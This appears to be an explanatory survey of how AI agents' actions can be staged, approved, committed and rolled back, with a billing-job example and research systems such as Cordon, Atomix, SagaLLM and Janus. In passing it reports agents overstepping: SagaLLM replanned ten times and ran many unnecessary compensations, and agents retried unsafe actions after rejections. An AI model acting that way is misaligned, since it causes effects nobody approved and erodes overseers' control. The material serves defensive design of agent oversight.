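Cordon validates the whole task before commit. The graph contains a path from the logs to the summary to the Slack message, so information derived from a secret is about to leave the system. Cordon blocks the message unless the channel is authorised to receive that information. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key could miss a reworded or encoded version, but the graph would still show the path.

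This caution also holds back harmless messages. A summary that reads only "the payment service timed out at 14:02" reveals nothing secret, but it would have the same link to the logs, so someone would have to approve it or write a more precise rule.

### Cordon's commit condition and crash recovery

Chen and colleagues treat the whole task, with its results, changes and permissions, as one transaction, T. They state the condition for committing it as:

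```
commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

where Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)
```

E is the task's outward actions, W is its file writes and D is its deletions. C is the set of constraints at time t: the user's current intent (I), the agent's authority (A) and the system's policy (P). In words, Cordon may commit a task only if the task satisfies the constraints in force at that moment, all its outward actions are still waiting, and Cordon can still undo its file changes.

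The constraints are marked with a time because they can change during a task. If a manager decides at noon to withdraw the billing agent's permission to email customers, emails the agent prepared that morning no longer satisfy the constraints. The arrow means that a commit requires all three conditions. The second condition fails if the agent has already sent one of its messages by another route.

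Before it commits, Cordon saves a commit manifest, a list of the staged file changes, deletions and outward actions. It then handles the files and the outward actions separately, because it can restore a file but can't recall a message. The manifest also allows Cordon to recover from a crash, depending on how far the task had got:

| When the crash happens | What Cordon does after restarting |
|---|---|
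| The task is prepared, but no command has run | Aborts the task |
| A command is partly finished | Asks for manual review, because it can't tell how far the command got |
| Validation is under way | Validates again |
| The manifest exists, but the commit is unfinished | Finishes the commit if the staged files and their targets are still consistent, and otherwise rolls back |

Outward actions need extra care. Suppose the crash comes while Cordon is sending the 40 billing emails. It has confirmation for 16, has handed over the 17th but received no answer, and has not started on the other 23. The 23 stay in the outbox, and Cordon does not resend the 16. It resends the 17th only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through. Without that evidence, it flags the email for someone to investigate, because resending it might give a customer the same apology twice. Each outbox entry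 also has an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting twice.

### How Cordon performed

Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows. The adapters modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the effect had taken place.

Two of the cases show why staging helped. In one, an agent ran a routine-looking helper command that also changed a sensitive login setting. The change wasn't visible in the command's text, but it appeared in shadow state. In the other, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox would have permitted each deletion, but Cordon could count the staged deletions and stop the task because there were too many.

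Chen and colleagues built the test suite themselves, so the result needs some caution. They combined nine categories of existing defence with five types of risk, including secrets in outgoing messages and mass deletions. Cordon was designed to catch these failures, and the adapters are simplified stand-ins for real products. A perfect score on the 45 cases is good evidence that the mechanism works as intended, but weaker evidence about attacks other people might devise.

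Another test compared Cordon's rollback with Git commands. The researchers scripted five tasks in which an agent takes a bad step, the system undoes it, and a check determines whether work can continue. They ran 15 trials per method:

| Method | Median time for the rollback | Median time for the whole recovery test | Median leftover differences | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
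| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind new files that Git was not tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of these, but Git still could not restore a changed file permission. Cordon was the most reliable method. The whole test took longer with it because it does more bookkeeping before anything goes wrong, but the difference was less than a tenth of a second and would rarely matter.

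Approval had a larger effect on speed. When Cordon's approval policy accepted everything, the 45 workflows took 31.35 seconds on average, including the wait for approval, which is 22.7% longer than the 25.55 seconds they took without Cordon. When the policy rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.64 seconds because many tasks ended early. A set policy made these decisions, and a person would need far more than a few extra seconds to read the change set properly.

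Chen and colleagues also tested whether Cordon interferes with harmless work. On a subset of τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service tasks, the success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference they attributed to normal variation. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, the success rate was 100% with and without Cordon. Holding effects back therefore did not seem to disrupt the agent's work, at least on tasks it could already do well.

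Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. An unsupported plug-in can still act directly on the outside world. The prototype also handles files less efficiently than BranchFS. For each command, it copies the working folder and then adds the staged changes, so commands take longer to start in larger projects. To limit the delay, it leaves out some large, frequently changing directories, including Git's own records and installed JavaScript packages.

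### The billing job with all three layers

No single system described here handles the whole billing job, but a company could combine them:

| Part of the job | Where the agent works | What waits for approval | What happens at commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice code | A file branch | Changed and deleted files | The system merges them into the shared code |
| Table migration | A database branch | The migration script and its test results | The script runs again, this time on production |
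| 40 emails | The effect outbox | Each email's recipient and text, with a link to the invoice behind it | The outbox sends them |

The agent would fix the code in its file branch and run the migration on its database branch. It would then run the new code against the database branch, find the 40 wrong invoices and write the emails. For the agent, this is close to doing the job for real. The main difference is that customers can't reply, so the agent can't learn from them that one of the invoices had already been corrected by phone.

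A lineage graph would also help with the selective approval problem in GitLab's proposal. The graph would record that the amounts in the emails come from the corrected code. If the reviewer rejects the code, the system could hold back all 40 emails too, without relying on the reviewer to remember the connection.

The three layers still commit separately. If the company merges the new code first and the migration then fails in production, the invoice software will depend on a table structure that does not exist. It is safer to run the migration first, provided the old code works with the new table, and then merge the code. The emails should be sent last because they are the only part that nobody can take back.

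## What do database transactions offer, and where does the analogy fail?

If the commit failed partway through, the company would be left with half of a change set, and nobody approved that half on its own. Databases have used transactions to deal with half-finished work since the 1970s. An agent's change set closely resembles a transaction, and several research systems treat it as one. The comparison works well when all the changes belong to one database. It gets weaker when they span several systems, and it fails for irreversible actions.

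### What a database guarantees

The standard example is a bank transfer, which subtracts money from one account and adds it to another. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, described transactions by their atomicity, consistency and durability. Two years later Haerder and Reuter, in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, added isolation and named the set ACID:

- Atomicity means all or nothing. If the computer crashes between the subtraction and the addition, the database removes the subtraction when it restarts.
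- Consistency means that a committed transaction leaves the data obeying the database's rules, such as a rule that every invoice must belong to a customer.
- Isolation means that other transactions running at the same time can't see the unfinished changes.
- Durability means that committed results survive any later crash.

Isolation prevents other people from seeing a transaction's unfinished changes. Without it, a colleague could make a decision based on a change that the database later rolls back. Shadow state hides an agent's unfinished changes in the same way.

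Durability explains why review should come before commit. Haerder and Reuter note that once a faulty transaction has committed, only a second transaction that works against it, a "countertransaction," can remove its effects.

Consistency in a database is a narrower guarantee than the word suggests. A database can reject an invoice that has no customer, but it will accept one with the wrong tax rate. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) make the same distinction for agents in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*. A system can determine whether an action stays within a budget, but it can only estimate whether the action is what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition to check against. The person who approves a change set is there to judge whether it matches what the user wanted.

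Transactions are also short. Haerder and Reuter assume one takes between 10 milliseconds and a second. They mention computer-aided design as an exception, because a step there can last days or weeks, which is too long to treat as indivisible. An agent's job that waits all afternoon for a reviewer has the same problem.

### Two-phase commit on the billing job

The billing change set involves a code repository, a database and an email provider. Each might be able to make its own change atomically, but none can undo a change in another. Two-phase commit addresses this by adding a coordinator, a program that collects promises before anyone acts. If all three systems supported it, the commit would go like this:

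1. The coordinator asks each system to prepare. The repository checks that the merge will work and reserves the branch. The database runs the migration without making it visible, saves enough information to finish it after a crash, and keeps the table locked. The email provider stores the 40 emails and checks that it can send them.
2. Each system votes yes or no. A system that votes yes can no longer back out on its own.
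3. If every vote is yes, the coordinator saves the decision "commit" to disk and tells the others. If any vote is no or missing, it decides "abort".
4. Each system carries out the decision and releases its locks.

Now suppose the coordinator crashes just after it receives three yes votes, and the database receives no decision. The database can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have already decided to commit and sent that decision to the repository, which has merged the code. The new code would then run against the old table. The database can't safely commit either, because the coordinator may have crashed before it decided anything and will abort when it restarts. The old code would then run against the new table. The database can query the other two systems for the decision, but if neither has received it, all three have to wait for the coordinator to restart. Meanwhile the billing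 table stays locked, and the company can't issue invoices.

This is called blocking. Vercel, a web hosting company, lists it among the protocol's main drawbacks, and *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) cites the risk of blocked agents as one reason for choosing a different method. Human approval should therefore never come between the votes and the decision, because the locks would then last as long as the review. Reviewers should approve the change set on staged copies before the protocol starts. The protocol itself normally takes seconds.

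The larger obstacle is that the email provider has no prepare step. Its interface accepts a message and sends it, and a caller can't request a binding promise to send the message later. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that web services, email servers and ordinary file operations generally lack such a step, and that no software placed on top of them can make up for its absence. According to Vercel, many hosted databases and message brokers don't support two-phase commit either. A provider has little reason to offer it to outside customers, since any customer's crashed program could tie up the provider's resources indefinitely.

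Some services offer something close to a transaction. An airline, for example, may hold a seat for a day and release it unless the customer confirms by then. Programmers call this pattern try-confirm-cancel, and it works only if the service has built all three operations.

An effect outbox solves part of the problem. If the outbox is a table in the billing database, a single transaction can commit the migration and the 40 queued emails together. But the transaction guarantees only that the emails are queued. The outbox still has to send them one at a time, and the provider may reject the 23rd.

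### Sagas

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a problem in a single database. Long transactions hold data that shorter ones need, so the shorter ones have to wait. The paper proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensation, C₁ to Cₙ, which is a new action that offsets the step. The system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensations make up for the ones that did.

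Suppose the billing job also credits the 40 customers for what they overpaid. As a saga, it would have four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Migrate the billing table | C₁: migrate it back |
| T₂ | Merge the corrected code | C₂: revert the merge |
| T₃ | Credit 40 customer accounts | C₃: charge the credits back |
| T₄ | Send 40 emails | None, apart from another email |

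If the third step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse:

```
Success:     T₁  T₂  T₃  T₄
T₃ fails:    T₁  T₂  C₂  C₁
```

The third step needs no compensation of its own because it is a transaction, and a failed transaction leaves no changes to undo. The order matters because the new code can't run on the old table.

A saga avoids long locks by giving up isolation. If the system retries the credits for ten minutes before abandoning them, the new code is live during that time and may issue a dozen invoices. Reverting the merge removes the code but leaves the invoices, and the reverse migration now has to handle rows created after it was written. A saga can therefore end in a state that is acceptable but different from the one it started in.

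Sagas don't replace review, since each step takes effect as soon as it commits. But when an approved change set covers several systems and at least one has no prepare step, committing it is a saga in practice. The change set should therefore include the compensations as well as the steps, so that a reviewer could see that the emails have no compensation.

### Atomix: running some actions and holding others

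Atomix, the research prototype by Mohammadi and colleagues, combines compensation with staging. It sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to whether it can be undone. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation.

| Effect class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel booking | Runs at once and returns the real result | Atomix treats the booking as final | Atomix runs the compensation, here a cancellation |
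| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Waits; the agent receives a notice that the write is staged | Atomix writes the file | Atomix discards the write |
| Irreversible and gated | Email or bank transfer | Waits; the agent receives a notice that the action is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

A variant of the reversible class covers actions that cost something to undo, such as a hotel booking with a cancellation fee.

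Only the bufferable and gated classes are deferred commit in the sense used so far. The hotel booking, by contrast, takes effect before anyone decides whether to keep it. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this in order to work with unmodified services. Booking immediately also gives the agent a real confirmation number, which it can use in its next step.

In Atomix, every tool needs an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies the tool's effect class, the resources it touches, an idempotency key and any compensating action. Atomix does not check whether these descriptions are correct.

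### How Atomix decides when to commit

Atomix separates running an action from settling it. When all the calls in a transaction have finished, the orchestrator (the software that runs the agents) seals the transaction, which fixes its list of reads and effects. If a tool tries to add another effect after that, Atomix rejects the new effect and aborts the transaction.

A sealed transaction may still have to wait for other agents. Each transaction gets an epoch, a number that records its place in the order. Each resource, such as a single invoice, has a frontier, which records how far along that order the work on the resource has been settled. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to e only when every transaction that touches the resource and has an epoch below e has either committed or aborted. The commit rule for a transaction T is:

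```
T is sealed, and frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)
```

R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, and e(T) is the highest epoch among T's recorded reads and effects.

Suppose a customer support agent is cancelling invoice 1042 at epoch 5 while the billing agent is correcting the same invoice at epoch 7. No earlier work is outstanding, so the frontier for invoice 1042 is already 5 and the support agent can commit. The billing agent has to wait because the frontier hasn't reached 7. When the cancellation is final, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 7. An agent working on invoice 1043 doesn't wait, because that invoice has its own frontier.

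Even if the billing agent waits, it may have read the invoice before the cancellation, so Atomix also checks version numbers, much as Kubernetes does. Here the invoice has changed since the agent read it, so Atomix aborts the agent's transaction and schedules a retry. Without this check, the agent could email a customer about an invoice that no longer exists.

The last check before commit is an optional "pre-commit hook", where a company can add its own test of the whole transaction. Atomix does not otherwise check whether a change makes sense. Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 invalid changes, and it committed all of them without a hook and none with a hook.

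The hook is the natural place for human approval, but a slow review would hold up other work. While the billing agent's transaction waits, the frontier for its 40 invoices can't pass that transaction's epoch, so every later transaction that touches one of those invoices has to wait too. This is much less disruptive than locking the whole table, but the wait could still last an afternoon.

When a transaction aborts, Atomix discards whatever it has held back and compensates the reversible actions, starting with those that depend on others. It then labels each effect "clean" if the compensation worked, "unresolved" if the compensation failed or did not exist, and "leaked" if an irreversible action took effect before the abort. These labels matter to whoever has to clean up. When Mohammadi and colleagues made compensations fail at random and turned the labelling off, 36 of 600 transactions looked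 clean but were not.

A commit can also fail partway. If Atomix releases the 40 emails and the provider keeps rejecting the 23rd, Atomix stops and records which ones went out. It can't do better without a prepare step at the provider.

### How Atomix performed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks in τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30% chance of failing, and there were several kinds of failure. In the most troublesome kind, the call took effect but returned an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether to retry. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent finished it and left no duplicate or leftover effects.

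With injected faults, Atomix succeeded on 17 of 30 tasks, or 57%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and reruns the failed part, succeeded on 16, or 53%, a statistical tie. The other six methods, including sagas, scored between 0 and 7%. Without injected faults, Atomix and most of the others had scored 60% on a set of ten tasks, so the faults lowered Atomix's score only slightly.

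Mohammadi and colleagues describe the 30% fault rate as a way of applying stress, and nobody expects that many tool calls to fail in normal use. Atomix's lead over the simpler method, which combines locks, a log and rollback, also depends on the benchmark. At the same fault rate on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, Atomix scored 57% and the simpler method scored 48%, up from 3% on τ-bench.

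The test of irreversible actions is more relevant to deferred commit. An agent prepared an email, and then something happened that should have stopped it, such as a tool failure, a timeout or a veto. There were 500 such cases for each method:

| Method | Emails sent that should not have been |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
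| Atomix with email mislabelled as reversible | 300 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out. The saga failed because it starts compensating only after the email has been sent. Checkpoint replay, which had tied with Atomix on recovery, failed because repeating a call can send the email again.

Atomix stopped every email, but so will any method that holds the email until the decision. Its advantage over the other two methods is convenience, since an adapter takes about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with roughly 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the locking method. The most worrying result came from the mislabelled version, in which one wrong entry in an adapter let through more than half of the emails. A resource list that is too narrow is also dangerous and led to 66 conflicting changes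 in 200 trials, while one that is too broad only made agents wait more.

The frontiers and version checks helped when agents competed. In 100 runs, four agents tried to cancel the same orders and change their delivery addresses. With a lock on each call, the agents produced about five contradictory results per run, such as a cancelled order with a new address. Atomix produced none. Locking each agent's whole workflow also prevented these results, but the agents had to wait for one another.

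The system's designers ran these tests themselves, using simplified versions of the rival methods and a prototype that runs on one machine. The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that compensation is a reasonable way to recover from failed bookings but a poor way to control emails.

### Who supplies the compensation?

Compensation requires knowing that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight" and which confirmation number it needs. In an ordinary saga, a programmer specifies this in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can prepare a compensation for every possible sequence.

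SagaLLM, by Chang and Geng, uses language models for much of this work. It plans a job for several agents, pairs each operation with a compensation, and records the dependencies between operations. If an airline cancels a flight, the system follows those dependencies to find the hotel and train bookings that no longer make sense. In the billing saga, it could in principle keep the corrected code when the credits fail, because the code does not depend on them.

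In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that a model can invent a compensation or pass it the wrong inputs. RAC keeps a log of every tool call, and ordinary software handles the rollback. It finds each compensation from pairs the developer has configured, or from an annotation the tool's maker has published through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of describing tools to agents. It uses a language model only if neither exists. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally undoes everything in reverse order. It doesn't attempt a partial rollback, so it would revert the corrected code too.

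A published annotation seems the best of these sources, because the people who built a booking service know how to cancel a booking and need to document it only once. But Perera and colleagues mostly tested RAC with the language model finding the pairs. In one task, an agent booked flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. SagaLLM succeeded in one of three runs with Gemini and in none of three with GPT-5.4, though Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to run it, so its results may not be fully representative. Three runs per model are too few to rank the systems, but they are enough to show that neither is dependable at a task with only two bookings to cancel.

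Compensations are also live actions with their own side effects. In one test where a machine had broken down permanently, SagaLLM ran without limits. It replanned ten times, used five million tokens and performed many unnecessary compensations before it stopped. In a real company, each of those compensations might cancel someone's booking.

RAC also has a more basic weakness. When it can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would block harmless operations that have no compensation, such as printing a line of text. But sending an email has no compensation either, so RAC would assume that it has no side effects. Cordon and Kubernetes make the safer choice and refuse operations whose effects nobody has declared. Perera and colleagues leave the problem to future work and suggest asking the user or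 having a model judge whether a tool has side effects.

### GoEx and the case for undo

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and undoing their mistakes later. At the time, people usually read a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that code is hard to read and that people judge results more easily. They suggested that tasting a cake is better than checking its recipe, but conceded that checking the process may be better for an audit report. Their system runs the action, shows the user the outcome, and offers an undo.

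GoEx handles each kind of action differently:

- For web services, it looks up the reverse of a call in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model proposes one, and GoEx records whether it worked. The idea is to let the model be wrong at most once per call. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves.
- For databases, it can generate a reverse operation, or it can hold the transaction open until the user decides. The second option gives a real guarantee but may make other users wait.
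- For files, it can generate a reverse operation or use Git to restore an earlier version.
- For actions with no undo, such as email, it limits the damage by restricting which accounts the agent can use. The prototype does this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service.

GoEx tests a model-generated database undo on a miniature database, also written by the model, before relying on it. This test can catch an undo that fails outright but may miss one that fails only on real data, such as a reverse migration that can't recover values the original migration discarded.

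Patil and colleagues argue from examples and don't measure whether people catch more errors in results than in code. Their argument is also weaker against staging than against permission prompts, because they compare reading an action before it runs with seeing its result afterwards. With staging, a reviewer can also see the result before it takes effect, for example by looking at the 40 corrected invoices on a database branch, and can reject it with nothing to undo. The open database transaction they describe is similar to staging, as is their proposal that services offer dry runs that preview the result of a call for the user's approval.

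Later systems mostly undo the actions that can be undone and hold back the rest. SagaLLM and RAC still rely on compensation, while Atomix also holds back actions that can't be undone. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) redefines all four ACID properties for agents. Under its version of atomicity, effects become visible only after the required checks succeed. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for the "recoverable" effects, which don't include an email that has already been sent. The paper's own system analyses data in a private workspace, where failed attempts are easy to discard.

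*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It finds more research on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or recovering it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

### A deposit that nobody refunds

Aborting a database transaction is always safe because it restores the starting state. Bhatia and Neuman describe an agent's task that can't be aborted safely. A user asks an assistant to secure a rental apartment and lets it pay a holding deposit, which the user loses if the application is not completed. The assistant pays, and the apartment comes off the market. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric ID, far more than the assistant may share. A security monitor detects the violation and stops the job before the application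 is complete, so the user stands to lose the deposit.

The monitor has protected the user's data, but the user has lost the deposit and received only an error message. A person handling the application could have negotiated with the agency, complained to a manager or decided the apartment was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman conclude that when an abort would cause a permanent loss, the system should first show the user what is at stake and let them choose.

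Bhatia and Neuman also want compensations to be sent along with permissions. SagaLLM keeps compensations in its plan, but the letting agency's agent never sees that plan and receives only a token that proves what it may do. If the token also included instructions for releasing a held payment, that agent could release it when the job failed. This would help with money that is still on hold but, as Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge, would not recover a forfeited deposit.

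Holding the deposit until the end would not work either. Atomix could put the payment behind its gate and report it to the assistant as queued, but the agency starts its checks only after it has the money. The job therefore needs two commits, one for the deposit and another for the documents. The user would approve the deposit separately and would have a good reason to ask, before paying, which documents the agency requires.

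Finally, Bhatia and Neuman argue that undo can become too convenient. If a system quietly reverses most mistakes, developers may let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, because asking for confirmation annoys people and errors seem harmless. They expect this to change how people and agents treat steps that can't be undone. They compare it to the theory that drivers with seatbelts take more risks, and propose that every rollback should count against the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near-misses.

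Bhatia and Neuman present this as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agents, and researchers still dispute the effect in drivers. A company could also avoid some of the danger by requiring more certainty for irreversible actions than for reversible ones, as they recommend. But that depends on someone labelling each action correctly, and easy undo gives developers a reason to apply the label "reversible" too loosely, since gated actions make the agent wait. Whether an action is reversible can also change over time. A hotel booking may be free to cancel on Monday but cost the full price to cancel by Thursday, so its reversibility can depend on how long the reviewer takes.

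## Is what was approved what gets committed, and who approved it?

A reviewer approves what is on the screen at that moment. The agent may have read the underlying records hours earlier, and the commit may come later still. Suppose the billing job's change set includes a credit for each of the 40 customers, and one customer's record changes during the day:

- **09:10** The agent reads the record, which shows that the customer overpaid $60 on invoice 1042.
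- **09:30** The agent adds a $60 credit and an apology email to the change set.
- **11:15** The customer phones, and a colleague in support credits the $60 by hand.
- **14:00** A reviewer compares the staged credit with the corrected invoice code, finds that they agree, and approves the change set.
- **14:05** The system commits it, and the customer gets the $60 twice.

Nobody was careless. The amount was right when the agent calculated it and still matched the code when the reviewer looked. The staged copy hid the agent's work from colleagues, as it should, but it also hid the colleague's credit from the agent and the reviewer. If the customer had phoned at 14:02, even a reviewer who checked the live record would have missed the credit.

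### Locks, version checks, rebasing and renewed review

A lock would prevent the double credit by stopping anyone else from changing the record until the commit, but it would also stop the colleague from helping a customer on the phone. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested locks on ten workloads in which agents competed for the same data. The agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per run, each waiting for something another held, and they finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one at a time. As with two-phase commit, holding the locks through a human review would make the waiting much worse.

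A version check, like those in Kubernetes and Atomix, lets everyone keep working and blocks the commit only if the record has changed since the agent read it. Terraform's stale-plan check is narrower and covers only Terraform's own records. The check has to cover everything the agent relied on. As *S-Bus* (2026) points out, checking only the record the agent is about to write misses changes to other records it has read.

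The drawback is false alarms, since the version also rises if the colleague merely corrects the spelling of the customer's name. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured this on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role. They made another change just before each commit and compared three checks:

| Question asked at commit | Harmless changes that blocked the commit | Unsafe commits under the conditions the researchers had listed |
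|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0 |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0 |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | 0% | 0 |

For the credit, the condition might be that nobody has yet refunded the overpayment on invoice 1042. Condition checks look best in the table, but they work only if someone has listed the right conditions. The researchers also tested five hazards that they had left out of the conditions, and the condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three of them. The other two involved changes in separate tables, and no check caught them. A company could reasonably use condition checks for routine actions and add version checks for irreversible ones, where a false alarm does less harm than a mistake.

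Ordinary software should record the version, because models copy it unreliably. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the model supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe commits, compared with none when the software kept the number itself. The models were small, and the worst of them misstated the version in 44% of its proposals. The check and the write should also happen in a single step. When another change always landed between them, checking first was no safer than not checking. With more natural timing, a change rarely landed between them.

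An email provider can't combine the check with the sending. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes the nearest equivalent, a single database transaction that checks that everything is current and places the email in the outbox. The remaining gap is the delivery delay rather than the hours the agent and the reviewer took.

When a check finds a conflict, the system might rebase the agent's work, which means reapplying it to the current version. Aegis OS does this for files with a three-way merge. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that edit building designs. That method also accounts for dependencies between edits.

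Rebasing would not reliably prevent the double credit, because the colleague's credit and the agent's can be separate rows that merge without conflict. Lyu and colleagues observed the same problem on a Kubernetes cluster. One agent was replacing a faulty version of some applications while another was setting up a trial copy of one of them. The second agent read the faulty version just before the first replaced it. Neither changed anything the other had written, and both reported success, but the trial copy ran the faulty version. A rebase also produces a result that the reviewer has not seen, even when every line in it comes from an approved change.

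The most cautious response is to start again. Under Salas's rule, the system rejects a proposal if anything it depended on has changed, ignoring unrelated changes, and the agent reruns the task from the current state. But in the *CoAgent* tests, rerunning whole tasks was slower than running the agents one at a time and used 83% more tokens (the units of text for which models are billed).

Lyu and colleagues instead tell the agent what has changed and let it redo only the affected steps. Their agents finished 1.4 times as fast as agents working in sequence and used 15% more tokens. They write to live systems immediately rather than deferring the commit, but an agent could repair a staged change set in the same way. In the billing job, it would drop one credit, rewrite one email and show the reviewer those two differences. The reviewer still needs to see them because their agents, using a cheap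 model, misjudged whether a change mattered in 5% of trials.

The information in a rejection also affects whether an agent retries an unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues found that agents retried after 48% of rejections when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and the current value.

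### Approving part of a change set

The selective approval in GitLab's proposal needs a dependency graph, which, like Cordon's lineage graph, records what each change relies on. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) uses such a graph to follow the effects of a changed fact from one decision to the next, and the same method works for a rejected change. In the billing job, each item below relies on the one before it:

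```
migration → corrected code → 40 amounts → 40 credits → 40 emails
```

| The reviewer rejects | What else has to wait | What can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of one email | Nothing | Everything else, including that customer's credit |
| One credit | The email announcing it | The other 39 credits and emails, the code and the migration |
| The corrected code | All 40 credits and emails | The migration, if the old code works with the new table |
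| The migration | Everything | Nothing |

*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) proposes that, in these cases, blocking an item should also block everything that depends on it, unless someone removes the dependency and checks the remainder again. For instance, the reviewer might reject the code because it is hard to maintain, even though its amounts are correct. An accountant could then confirm the 40 amounts independently, and the credits would no longer depend on the code. The graph should therefore mark dependent changes for another look instead of deleting them. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* likewise holds that a decision can survive the loss of one reason if another is enough to support it.

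The agent tested the migration and the code together, so the results do not show that the migration works alone. The system should rerun the tests on the smaller change set and ask the reviewer to approve that exact set. A missing link in the graph would do more harm than an unnecessary one. If the graph did not connect a credit to its email, a customer could receive an apology promising a refund that never arrives.

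### Tying an approval to one exact change set

All these checks need a precise record of what the reviewer approved. Software can identify a change set by its digest, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. Changing a single character produces a different digest. A University of Texas lecture, UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, uses digests in a sequence of four steps:

1. **Prepare.** The agent writes out the exact operation, including its targets, values, timing and preconditions. Ordinary software checks that the targets exist and that the agent may request this kind of action.
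2. **Approve.** A person approves the digest of that description, not a general goal such as "fix the invoices".
3. **Verify.** Just before execution, the software calculates the digest again and rechecks the preconditions against the live system.
4. **Execute.** The software carries out the operation and saves a receipt that records what actually changed.

For the billing job, the approval might contain:

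```
change set:     digest of the code, migration, 40 credits and 40 emails
target:         main branch, production billing database, email provider
action:         commit once
preconditions:  invoice 1042 is at version 17 and has no credit; ...
approver:       the reviewer's authenticated account
expires:        14:15
nonce:          a random value that works only once
```

The nonce prevents anyone from using the approval twice. The expiry, 15 minutes in the lecture's example, limits the delay between approval and commit. Only the preconditions cover the five hours before the approval. At 14:05 the software would find that invoice 1042 already had a credit, and it would stop. Under UT Austin's rule, the agent must then prepare a new description for approval. If no reviewer is available, the action waits.

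Payment law already ties approval to the details of the payment. Under *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a set of rules for electronic payments, the code that authorises a payment becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes. For batches, a rule cited in a question published by the European Banking Authority (EBA) ties the authorisation to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, that rule would allow someone to swap two customers' amounts after approval, so the digest for the 40 credits should cover each customer's amount.

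A digest detects changes only to the content it was computed from. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, studied approvals that cover a single file, such as a deployment script that reads its settings from other files. In the history of 20 public code repositories, 542 saved changes altered something such a script would read, and 296 of them (55%) did not change the script itself. An approval tied only to the script would have remained valid after all 296. Tying the approval to a snapshot of the whole repository solves this for a change set that runs once. Standing permissions need a list of the relevant files instead, and Hossen found that coding agents are not quite reliable enough to write it. Their lists were complete in 59 of 62 runs, but two of the three incomplete lists were for approving a Terraform deployment and included no Terraform files.

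The approved operation can also do more than the reviewer saw. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update that marks an invoice as paid and sets off a database trigger (code that runs automatically), which adds a notification nobody approved. The paper's system makes the update in an open transaction, compares the actual changes with the approved ones, and rolls everything back if they differ. In tests on 206 business tasks, it let every correct operation through and stopped every incorrect commit. It works only where it can inspect the changes before they become permanent.

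### Janus: no effect without a record

The system in *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) doesn't release an effect until the proposal, the decision and any person's answer are safely on disk. Many systems write their log after they act, so a crash between sending a payment and recording it leaves no record of the payment. Each log entry in *Janus* includes a fingerprint of the one before it, and the system signs the log, so nobody without the signing key can alter an old entry unnoticed. Arslan killed the software at 225 points in a set of test workflows, and each workflow resumed and reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. Under light load, the checks and records added about 5 milliseconds to a step.

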